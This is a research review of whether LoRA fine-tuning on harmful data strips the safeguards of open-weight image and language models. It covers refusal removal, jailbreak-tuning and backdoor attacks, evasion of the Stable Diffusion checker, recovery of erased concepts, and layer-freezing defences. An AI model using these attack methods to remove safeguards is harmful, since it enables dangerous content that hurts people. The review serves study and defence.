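# Does LoRA Fine-Tuning on Harmful Data Undo the Safeguards of Open-Weight Image and Language Models, and Which Components Are Responsible?

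## LoRA, the parts of a generative model, and where the safeguards sit

A generative model produces images or text in response to a written prompt. Its output depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers. Others publish them, which lets anyone download, run and change the model. Stable Diffusion, which makes images, and Meta's Llama 2, which writes text, are well-known open-weight models. Developers usually build in safeguards before release so that the model declines or fails to produce sexual, violent or otherwise dangerous material.

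Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it further, which is called fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a popular method that takes little compute. This report examines whether LoRA training on harmful data removes the safeguards, and which parts of the model are responsible. Harmful fine-tuning uses examples of the unsafe content or behaviour itself, while benign fine-tuning uses harmless examples, such as drawings in one style, and can weaken safeguards by accident. Many studies of image models tested only benign fine-tuning, so their results do not show what harmful data would do.

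### How LoRA changes a model

Most of a model's weights sit in matrices. Each matrix W multiplies an incoming vector x and passes on the result, Wx. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in every matrix, which takes a lot of memory and leaves the user with a second complete copy of the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze W and train a small correction beside it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

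If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank. The constant α sets the strength of the correction. Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as before.

When r = 1, A is a single row and B a single column. The layer measures how strongly the input matches one pattern and adds that much of one direction to the output. At rank 16, there are up to sixteen such pairs of pattern and direction. The rank limits how many independent directions the correction can use but not how large it is, so a low-rank change can still be drastic. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough to adapt GPT-3 to their tasks, although its matrices allowed a rank of 12,288.

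LoRA trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning. Each attention matrix in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 is 4096 by 4096 and holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A hold 4096 × 16 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the original. The model has 32 layers with four attention matrices each, and adapting all 128 at rank 16 trains about as many numbers as one original matrix contains.

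The trained A and B matrices make up a small file, the adapter. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the size of a saved model from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by adapting two matrices per layer at rank 4. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) compares adapters, which people download and attach to a model they already have, to software plugins. A user can also add BA to W and save the result as an ordinary model, which runs at the original speed. Subtracting BA restores the original weights and any safeguards they held.

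Hu and colleagues note that LoRA can be applied to any subset of a model's weight matrices, but for simplicity they adapted only the attention matrices. Five years later, *BaLoRA* (2026) describes the method as adding the small matrices to every linear layer. Two studies that report "LoRA fine-tuning" may therefore have changed quite different parts of a model.

### From prompt to image

An image model of the Stable Diffusion family consists of several networks that run in sequence. First, a text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors. In the early versions, this encoder is part of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Next, the denoiser, which is a U-Net in older models and a transformer in many newer ones, starts from random noise in a compressed form and removes some of it at each step until a picture remains. A decoder then expands the result into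 pixels.

Cross-attention carries the prompt into the denoiser. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of image-model safeguards, describes the computation. The unfinished image supplies queries Q, the prompt vectors supply keys K and values V, and the layer adds softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V to the image features, where d is the length of a key vector. Each region of the image therefore receives a weighted mix of the prompt vectors, with the most weight on those that match it best.

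The remaining layers of the denoiser hold visual knowledge that needs no cue from the prompt. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compares two similar generated pictures of a car, only one of them from a prompt containing the word "car". Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word, while self-attention, in which parts of the image influence one another, contributed both times. A safeguard confined to cross-attention therefore leaves much of the model's visual knowledge intact.

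The last part is the safety checker, a separate classifier that replaces flagged images with a black one. Its makers did not document it, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out what it does from the code. It converts the finished image into a CLIP vector and measures the similarity to 17 fixed vectors, each representing an unsafe concept. If any similarity exceeds its threshold, the checker blacks out the image. All 17 concepts are sexual, so it does not block violence or gore. It also blocks some harmless images, including 8 of 15 in one trial that showed Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit.

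### Inside a language model

A language model is a single network. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into vectors and sends these through a stack of similar layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. The attention block has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and output. The MLP has two in the design that Hu and colleagues describe, and three in the Llama models. These matrices store the model's knowledge and grammar as well as its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

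### Where the safeguards sit

Developers can intervene before training by filtering the data. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed explicit images from its training set. When Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 test prompts through it, a nudity detector found exposed body parts in 417 images, about half the 796 it found for the unfiltered version 1.4.

An aligned text encoder works on the prompt. *SafeText* (Hu, Jiang and Gong, 2025) fine-tunes only the encoder, so that unsafe prompts yield vectors far from their old ones while safe prompts keep nearly the same vectors. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), such an encoder can be moved to other image models that also use CLIP. However, the unsafe content is still in the denoiser, because this method leaves the denoiser unchanged.

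Concept erasure can be done by editing the denoiser, the network that generates the image. Gandikota and colleagues take a frozen copy of the model, measure how its noise prediction shifts when the prompt names the unwanted concept, and train the edited model to shift the other way. They can confine the edit to the cross-attention layers, which suits an artist's name, or to the other layers, which they found worked best for nudity because nudity also appears when the prompt doesn't mention it. MACE, another erasure method, uses LoRA on the cross-attention layers, so the safeguard and the later fine-tuning may well be edits of the same form to the same matrices.

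Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. Developers typically collect human or AI judgements of which answers are safe, then use reinforcement learning to make safe answers more likely. This changes the model's ordinary weights.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | What a LoRA update can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | In no one place: the weights never learned the content, or learned less of it | Act directly: there is nothing to switch off, but training can add the content |
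| Aligned text encoder | Weights of the text encoder | Change it directly if the adapter covers the encoder; an adapter on the denoiser alone changes only how the model uses the prompt vectors |
| Concept erasure | Weights of the denoiser, in cross-attention or other layers | Change it directly if the adapter covers the denoiser; an adapter on the text encoder alone changes only the vectors the denoiser receives |
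| Safety checker | Separate classifier after the decoder | Change only what it receives, the finished images |
| Refusal training | Attention and MLP matrices of a language model | Change it directly |

Training the text encoder alone can weaken safeguards located elsewhere, and this indirect effect can be strong. Someone who runs Stable Diffusion at home doesn't need an adapter to get past the safety checker because, as Gandikota and colleagues point out, the code is public and the checker is easy to disable. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, extend the point to every defence that acts while an open-weight model is generating. LoRA's effect on the checker therefore matters mainly on websites that run other people's adapters and keep the checker on.

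### Three meanings of "undo"

To say that fine-tuning "undoes" a safeguard can mean three different things, and they call for different evidence.

Further training may restore an ability that the original model had and a developer trained it to suppress, such as drawing nudity or answering harmful questions. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) use the term "erasure persistence" for how well an erased concept stays away under later fine-tuning, and report that LoRA and similar methods can weaken or reverse erasure. When they fine-tuned erased models, the outputs of certain attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer) moved closer to those of the original model than the outputs of other heads did. This is consistent with the idea that erasure had suppressed some of the original model's mechanisms without removing them.

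A filter may flag unsafe output less often after fine-tuning. The safety checker's weights and thresholds stay fixed, but an adapter can change how images look so that they match the 17 reference vectors poorly. A drop in the number of black images is weak evidence of this, since the model may have produced fewer unsafe images. A better measure is the share of unsafe images that pass the checker, with a separate judge deciding which images are unsafe.

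The model may instead learn content it never had. This is the meaning that matters for filtered training data, but it is the hardest to establish because we can rarely be certain that the model never had the content. Friedrich and colleagues trained an image model on 7.85 million images after removing everything that one classifier flagged. On a set of mostly adversarial prompts, 16.6% of its outputs were still unsafe. Keeping only images that passed all four of a set of classifiers reduced this only to 13.6%. They suspect that the model combines individually harmless parts into unsafe images.

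The kind of training data helps show whether an adapter restored an old ability or taught a new one. If an adapter trained on harmless drawings brings nudity back, the ability must already have been in the model, whole or in pieces, because the drawings could not have taught it. If the training images show nudity, the adapter may have restored the old ability, taught a new one, or both. Telling these apart requires a control, such as running the same training on a model that was never trained on nudity.

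### How researchers measure the damage

Attack success rate, the most common measure, is the share of test prompts that yield the unsafe output. For a backdoor (a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger in the input), it is the share that yield the planted output. Its weakness is that it depends on who judges the outputs and how many attempts are made. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that translate a harmful request into a less common language. The rate was 96.0% when every answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model graded the answers for content. In one batch of 50 responses, 31 only translated the request back into English. Repetition also inflates the rate. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success.

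Phrase matching is also common in studies of fine-tuning. Lermen and colleagues used it for one of their two refusal tests, and for the other a person also read all 886 answers from their fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model.

The StrongREJECT score tries to measure how much help an answer gives. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, have a language model decide whether the answer is a refusal and rate how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1, and then

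score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2

A refusal scores 0. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or 0.625. In a comparison with human ratings of 1,361 responses, phrase matching overstated harmfulness by an average of 0.48 on the same 0-to-1 scale, while this score overstated it by 0.01. The difference matters for fine-tuning because a poorly trained adapter can leave a model that no longer refuses but produces nonsense. The score's average error was 0.20 on answers that people found harmful to some degree, compared with 0.08 over all responses, so small differences between two fine-tuned models are not very reliable.

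For images, most studies use automated detectors. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, and Q16 classifies whole images as safe or harmful. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, tested both on labelled images. When NudeNet reported nudity, it was right about 99% of the time, but it found only 50 to 57% of the nude images. Q16 found fewer than 6% of the model-generated nude images. A low count after erasure may therefore partly reflect images that the detector missed.

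NudeNet can also overcount nudity, depending on which body parts are included. Liu and colleagues counted only genitals, breasts, buttocks and the anus. *ScaleErasure* (2026) also counts armpits and bellies, which make up 680 of the base model's 1,042 "nudity" detections. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) sets NudeNet's threshold at 0.8, above the default, to offset false alarms. These differences make counts from different papers hard to compare. Broader classifiers also disagree with one another. The four that Friedrich and colleagues used rated between 9.2% and 19.3% of one model's images unsafe. All four ranked the main models in the same order, however, so a before-and-after comparison with one detector is more reliable than any absolute rate.

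To check the automated labels, Alam and colleagues had three people label 250 images as safe or unsafe, then compared the majority view with the combined output of NudeNet and a second classifier, LLaVA-Guard. Together, the classifiers wrongly flagged 10% of the safe images and missed 11% of the unsafe ones. But people also disagree about what is harmful. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 raters how harmful they found 1,000 generated images with their prompts. Agreement was 0.24, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The researchers chose these images because earlier raters had disagreed about them, so agreement on plainly explicit pictures is probably much higher.

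## Attack tests on language models trained on harmful data

LoRA can change the same matrices that refusal training modified, so language models offer the most direct test of whether an adapter that takes little compute to train can undo a safeguard.

### Removing refusals from Llama 2-Chat

In 2023, Lermen and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on harmful instructions paired with compliant answers. They trained adapters for Meta's Llama 2-Chat in three sizes, up to 70 billion parameters, and for Mixtral, another open-weight model. Generating the data and renting one GPU cost less than $200.

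Before fine-tuning, the largest Llama model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions (95%). Afterwards it refused 5 (0.6%). It also refused only 5 of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, an older test set. When the researchers added 103 questions about copyright, the model refused 1.9% of all 886 questions, which implies about a dozen refusals on copyright. The adapter had therefore weakened refusals on a subject missing from its training data.

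Lermen and colleagues also tested a simple jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals. With the jailbreak alone, the original models still refused 35 to 55% of the AdvBench instructions. With the adapters attached as well, the smallest and largest models refused none. General ability did not decline, as the largest model's accuracy went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

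These results showed that the attack was cheap and worked on a large model. They are weaker evidence of how good the harmful answers were, because the main measure was whether the model refused. Lermen and colleagues kept the weights and training data private to prevent misuse, so others cannot repeat the experiment exactly.

### Tests across 21 models

In *TamperBench*, the broadest test so far, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters each. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against attack.

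The researchers tested each model against nine attacks. Six trained the model on harmful data, two trained it on harmless text, and one perturbed its internal vectors while it ran, without changing its weights. For each pair of model and training attack, the researchers ran 40 trials with different training settings. They discarded every trial in which the model lost more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with ten options per question. A model that began at 45%, for example, had to score at least 40.5%. For each pair, they reported the remaining trial with the highest StrongREJECT score, which measures from 0 to 1 how specifically and convincingly a model complies.

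Every model had at least one attack that took it above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The averages over all 21 models were close together:

| Attack with harmful data | What it trains | Average StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning | LoRA adapter | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 0.82 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | LoRA adapter | 0.81 |
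| Backdoor jailbreak-tuning | LoRA adapter | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning in French | All weights | 0.76 |
| Style-modulation jailbreak-tuning | LoRA adapter | 0.76 |

Jailbreak-tuning adds fixed wording to the harmful training examples so that the model learns to comply when that wording appears. In the competing-objectives version, the wording includes an instruction to answer that conflicts with the model's training to refuse. This version, itself a form of LoRA fine-tuning, was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models.

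After the malicious attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct still refused about 10% of harmful requests on average. Its answers averaged 4.82 out of 5 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness. Rescaling these ratings and multiplying by the 90% of requests it did not refuse gives a score of about 0.85, which matches the average that Hossain and colleagues report for this model. The score falls short of a perfect 1 mostly because of the remaining refusals, since the answers themselves were rated close to the maximum.

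Some of these scores should be compared with the model's score before the attack. Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64, so its final 0.90 is due in good part to weak refusal training. A lower score also doesn't always mean stronger safeguards. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter version, because it wrote worse answers. The two models refused almost equally often (12% and 10%).

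The published score is probably also slightly inflated, because the researchers used the same test to choose the best of up to 40 trials and to report the result. The choice of judge affects the score more. A second automated judge, a small model trained to imitate StrongREJECT ratings, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 0.76 where the first had given 0.85, though both scores indicate that the model mostly complies with harmful requests.

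#### Larger models and smaller datasets

Hossain and colleagues ran a smaller set of tests on larger models, with 30 trials and only 64 harmful examples. LoRA fine-tuning took Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93. The 8-billion-parameter models in the same families had reached 0.81 and 0.83 with 1,350 examples. These results give no sign that size protects models, but they don't show that larger models are easier to attack, because the data and the number of trials differed.

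Sixty-four examples are far too few to teach a model the content of the many different harmful answers it then gives. Most of that content must already have been in the weights, so the training mainly restored a suppressed ability by removing the model's tendency to refuse. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the number of examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best scores somewhat, from around 0.63 to around 0.7.

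#### Harmless training data

For the two benign attacks, Hossain and colleagues trained models on passages from books, using LoRA in one and full fine-tuning in the other. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 across the two, compared with 0.85 for the malicious attacks. Harmless LoRA training can therefore weaken refusals, as earlier studies had found, but much less than harmful training does.

Even the figure of 0.35 overstates how harmful a model is likely to become by accident, because the researchers searched for the training settings that made the model most harmful, whether the data was harmful or harmless. Someone adapting a model to write fiction would choose settings that produce good fiction, and would pick the most harmful ones only by chance.

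### Why the attacker's model must stay capable

Without the limit on lost ability, the search can select a model that complies with every request but retains little knowledge. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, the full fine-tuning run with the highest harm score cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%, where guessing would give about 10%. Such a model may still answer harmful questions fluently and confidently, but there is little reason to trust its answers.

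The limit also makes comparisons between attacks fairer, because heavy training can make a model more compliant but less competent. MMLU-Pro is a reasonable proxy for general competence. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by 10% or more, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and one coding test usually fell by at least as much (in 79 to 89% of cases, depending on the test). But scores on a test of biology research skills did not track MMLU-Pro scores, so a model can stay within the limit and still have lost the particular skill a dangerous request requires.

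StrongREJECT does not settle this either, since it does not test whether an answer would work. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025), OpenAI trained its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then tested it. The trained model performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. By this measure, the danger of losing the safeguards depends on how capable the underlying model is, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since then.

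### How far safety scores can mislead

Automated judges can also rate a broken model as dangerous. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues examined this problem in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), using LoRA training on harmless data only. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on five datasets, with four LoRA settings each, and saved every model after each of five passes through the data, which gave 400 versions to compare. Four of the datasets have answers that a program can check, so the researchers could see whether the training had worked before testing whether it had made the model less safe.

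One dataset, ARC, consists of school science questions with one-letter answers. After training on it, the most accurate version of Qwen-3-8B gave harmful responses to 35.8% of 1,840 unsafe prompts, up from 6.8%, according to the classifier Llama Guard. For Qwen-3-4B, the rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. These increases may overstate the damage to the safeguards. When the researchers read outputs from similar models, they found that many had learned to answer everything with a single letter, including requests for dangerous information, and that Llama Guard had labelled many of those letters unsafe.

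Training on mathematics problems, where the answers are full sentences, gave a very different picture:

| Model | Harmful responses before | After LoRA training on mathematics | After LoRA training on one-letter answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 6.5% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 48.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 35.8% |

Mathematics training made Qwen-3-4B much safer by this measure but barely changed the 8-billion-parameter models. Even the direction of a small change can depend on the test: after mathematics training, Llama-3.1-8B was safer on one set of unsafe prompts and less safe on another. The results also depended on the classifier used to judge responses. As the smallest Llama model went through more training on general instructions, its harmfulness as rated by Llama Guard fell, while its compliance rate according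 to a second classifier rose. Harmfulness and compliance differ because a model can respond to a dangerous question with safe advice.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to harmful training data. The benign results are the most vulnerable to it because the changes are small and can go in either direction. A figure such as the 0.35 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct therefore calls for some caution, although high StrongREJECT ratings require specific content, so a stray letter should receive a low one.

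The results for harmful LoRA training are more reliable. The changes are far larger, the training answers are ordinary prose, and the limit on lost ability excludes the most badly damaged models. Hossain and colleagues also read ten responses from each of eight models before and after harmful LoRA training. Twelve of the responses from the original models were incoherent, but only one was after the attack. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had refused three of the ten requests, answered all ten directly. A direct answer is not always harmful, and ten responses per model is a small sample, but incoherence does not explain the high scores.

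### Does LoRA do more or less damage than full fine-tuning?

LoRA changes a model in only a few directions, but the change can still be large, and undoing refusal may not take many directions. LoRA may therefore not preserve safeguards better than full fine-tuning, even though intuitively it should leave more of the original model intact.

Early evidence suggested that LoRA damaged safeguards more than full fine-tuning did. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) studied LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. LLaVA was built by fine-tuning Vicuna, a language model that mostly refused harmful requests. Its training data was meant to be harmless, but Llama Guard flagged 247 samples as unsafe. Zong and colleagues compared LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same data, then repeated the comparison without the flagged samples. The table gives the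 attack success rate on AdvBench with text-only prompts.

| Model and training data | Before fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, original data | 3.3% | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| 7 billion parameters, flagged samples removed | 3.3% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 13 billion parameters, original data | 0.4% | 2.1% | 4.4% |
| 13 billion parameters, flagged samples removed | 0.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% |

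With the original data, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning at both model sizes. After the flagged samples were removed, the difference nearly vanished at 7 billion parameters and reversed at 13 billion. Zong and colleagues conclude that LoRA learns more readily from small amounts of data, so it learns from a few unsafe examples that would have little effect in full fine-tuning.

That is plausible, but it rests on small numbers. For the larger model with the original data, the gap is 23 successful prompts against 11, out of 520. The researchers also relied on phrase matching, which tends to overstate harm. On a second set of 200 unsafe questions, the larger LoRA model still did worse after the cleaning, at 10.5% against 6.5%.

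TamperBench found almost no difference between LoRA (0.81) and full fine-tuning (0.82), but the two teams tested the methods under different conditions. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues used large amounts of harmful data and searched for the best settings for each method, so both methods came close to the highest scores these models reach. This would hide any difference in how quickly the methods learn from a few bad examples. Zong and colleagues tested a handful of unsafe samples in a mostly harmless dataset, where such a difference could appear.

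How LoRA compares with full fine-tuning may also depend on the safeguard. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove a body of knowledge, in this case biology with possible uses in weapons. LoRA and full fine-tuning did not succeed equally on the same models, but the better of the two matched or beat the best prompt-based attack on 64 of 65 versions.

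Che and colleagues restored much of the unlearned knowledge with at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. The unlearning method that scored best overall had lowered accuracy on the biology test from 0.70 to 0.26, and the strongest tampering attack raised it back to 0.66. So little training could hardly have taught the subject from scratch, which suggests that unlearning had hidden most of the knowledge without removing it. The study also tested refusals and found that all its safety-trained models were vulnerable to tampering.

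*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) used LoRA to add refusals to models that already reasoned well, and found that they still reasoned well afterward. Because this training was meant to make the models safer, the result does not show that safeguards survive LoRA fine-tuning on harmful data. The paper distinguishes its experiment from fine-tuning a model that is already safe, and cites earlier work in which both LoRA and full fine-tuning weakened safeguards.

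Someone who sets out to remove refusals will get about the same result with either method, but LoRA needs fewer computing resources. It is still unclear whether LoRA is riskier for a user whose data contains a few harmful examples. Answering that would require a direct comparison that varies the share of harmful data and tunes each method's hyperparameters separately.

### Do defences hold?

Developers of open-weight models have to build in defences before release because they can't control later training. A defence applied after fine-tuning, such as SafeLoRA, can help a careful user, but an attacker would leave it out. SafeLoRA takes a finished adapter and pulls its changes back towards the directions that distinguish the safety-trained model from the same model before safety training. In tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, it cut harmful responses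 from 6.9% to 3.2% with almost no loss of accuracy.

Defences for open-weight models aim to preserve safeguards through training that the developer never sees. During safety training, TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, then adjusts the original so that the attacked copy stays safe. Booster similarly penalises the model for how much it would learn from one harmful training step. SDD trains the model to give fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful questions, in the hope that harmful training will then damage its general ability.

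The first version of the TAR paper claimed that safeguards would last through thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but a later version lowered this to hundreds. Che and colleagues found that TAR resisted most of their attempts to restore unlearned biology knowledge, but their TAR models also struggled to write fluently. Hossain and colleagues saw a related problem in the hardened Llama model released by TAR's developers. Its worst-case harm score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but accuracy rose only to 24% when a language model graded the answers for content.

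Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models, producing 21 defended versions. At full strength, the attacks largely overcame the defences. Four of the defences, including Booster and SDD, left the average harm score within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models. Two other defences ruined the Llama models' general ability and still left average harm scores of at least 0.70.

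They gave Booster and a variant of TAR a second chance, with defence settings tuned against a weaker LoRA attack. That attack ran for at most 64 steps, and only 2% of its data was harmful. Here the defences did some good:

| Model and tuned defence | Weak attack, no defence | Weak attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Booster | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3-8B, Booster | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR variant | 0.39 | 0.22 |

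Against the full LoRA attack, every version of these two defences, tuned or not, still ended at 0.82 or higher. Booster's drop to 0.07 is a success, but only on one model and against an attacker who stops early. This result is more relevant to someone who trains briefly on data containing a few harmful examples than to someone who wants to remove the model's refusals.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the defences, because several were designed for weaker attacks and one mainly for harmless fine-tuning. The TAR variant in the second test simulates one-step attacks during training, whereas the original simulates 64-step attacks. The 21 defended versions also used default settings, although tuning usually reduced the damage to general ability. Better settings may therefore reduce this damage and make the methods more effective against accidental loss of safeguards, but nothing in the results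 suggests that they would stop a determined attacker.

Conclusions about particular defences have already changed. An earlier abstract of *TamperBench* named Triplet, which the later version calls CRL, as a leading defence. In the later results, the released CRL model scored 0.26 after benign training, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model (lower is better), but both models averaged 0.85 under malicious attacks.

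*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) showed that simpler methods without training also defeat some of these defences. Refusal training and the methods that reinforce it leave most of the harmful knowledge in the weights, whereas filtering the original training data often takes much more computation to undo, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute. The protection from filtering may not last, however.

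## Which layers and matrices matter in language models: ablation and probing studies

Hossain and colleagues needed only 64 harmful examples to make large language models comply with harmful requests. A change that takes so little training might well be confined to one part of the network. If so, developers could protect that part or repair it after an attack.

Researchers look for the responsible components in two ways. In an ablation study, they adapt, freeze or repair one part of the model, leave the rest unchanged and measure how often the model refuses. In a probing study, they record a layer's activations (the vectors it passes to the next layer) and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from them, such as whether the prompt is harmful. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains that information, but researchers need an intervention to test whether the model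 uses it.

The components in question are layers and the matrices inside them. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, each with seven matrices.

### The depth at which refusal returns

The most thorough ablation study is *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026). They trained LoRA adapters on 5 to 100 harmful examples for six models from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Yi families, with roughly 8 to 14 billion parameters each. The original models refused at least 91% of harmful AdvBench requests, but after training on 100 examples they refused at most 6%.

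Lee and colleagues used activation patching to locate the damage. They ran the original and damaged models on the same text and, at one chosen layer, replaced the damaged model's activations with the original's, both for the prompt and for every token of the answer. The later layers then processed these clean activations with their damaged weights. The researchers repeated this at different depths and counted refusals each time.

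Refusal returned abruptly as the patch moved to deeper layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching restored refusal to at most 5% at layer 12, 77 to 91% at layer 15, and at least 90% at layer 18. The researchers define the transition depth as the shallowest measured layer where a patch restores half of the refusal that patching can restore. Across the six models, it lay between 47 and 81% of the way up the network. Clean activations from a harmless prompt restored almost no refusal, so the patch had to carry information about the harmful request.

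A patch at layer 15 replaces everything that layers 0 to 15 computed but leaves the altered weights in layers 16 to 31 in place. The model still refuses, so the changes in those upper layers were not enough on their own to stop it from refusing. This suggests that the lower half of the network is the part to protect.

### What happens when those layers are frozen

An earlier paper, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), identified a run of middle layers that a safety-trained model uses to tell malicious requests from ordinary ones, and froze them during fine-tuning as a defence. This largely preserved refusal in tests on backdoor data and ordinary instructions.

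Lee and colleagues tested the idea against an attacker who trains on harmful answers and knows which layers are frozen. They froze every layer up to the transition depth and repeated the attack with 100 examples. On all six models, the refusal rate was still 4% or less after the attack.

| Model (number of layers) | Frozen layers | Transition depth without freezing | Transition depth with freezing | Unsafe answers without freezing | Unsafe answers with freezing |
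|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 0–17 | 15 | 27–28 | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tulu-3-8B (32) | 0–15 | 15 | 17 | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo-2-7B (32) | 0–16 | 15–18 | 18 | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo-2-13B (40) | 0–20 | 19 | 22–23 | 89–95% | 23–63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (48) | 0–31 | 31 | 35–40 | 92–98% | 65–84% |
| Yi-1.5-9B (48) | 0–39 | 36–40 | 43 | 87–96% | 70–86% |

The ranges cover three training runs per model, and Llama Guard judged which answers were unsafe.

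Llama-3.1-8B gives the clearest evidence that the damage moved. With layers 0 to 5 frozen, the transition stayed at layer 15, because the attack could still change the layers it had used before. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, the transition moved to layer 27 or 28. Changes to the upper layers were now enough to stop refusal, although they had not been in the unrestricted attack. As the researchers froze more layers, the total size of the update fell to 55% of the unrestricted attack's, but the average change to each trainable matrix grew to 157%.

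They also tested this in reverse by copying activations from the attacked model into the original one. Doing so at layer 28 cut the original model's refusal rate from at least 93% to zero, while activations from an adapter trained on harmless data left the rate at 78 to 85%.

Freezing reduced harm somewhat, as the table's last column shows. Across the six models, answers that contained no standard refusal phrase but were still safe rose from 7% to 30%. Two thirds of these included a legal or ethical warning, and typically the model restated the request and then called it illegal. The refusal rate alone therefore slightly understates the benefit of freezing. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network had almost no such effect, so the benefit depended on which layers were frozen, not just how many.

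The result also does not depend on LoRA or on this choice of layers. Lee and colleagues used full fine-tuning and froze the layers that the safety-layers paper had published for four models. Refusal rates still fell from above 92% to between 0 and 19%. The published layers did not clearly protect better than an equally wide band elsewhere in any of the four models.

Freezing worked much better when there was little harmful data. After training on five harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B with layers 0 to 17 frozen still refused at least 91% of harmful requests, compared with 5% or less without freezing. The protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. After training on a mixed set of 100 examples, five of them harmful, the model with frozen layers refused 74 to 92% of harmful requests and still learned the harmless task. With 15 harmful examples, it refused only 8 to 14%. A company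 that fine-tunes models for customers could freeze these layers to protect against accidental contamination, but an attacker can add more harmful data.

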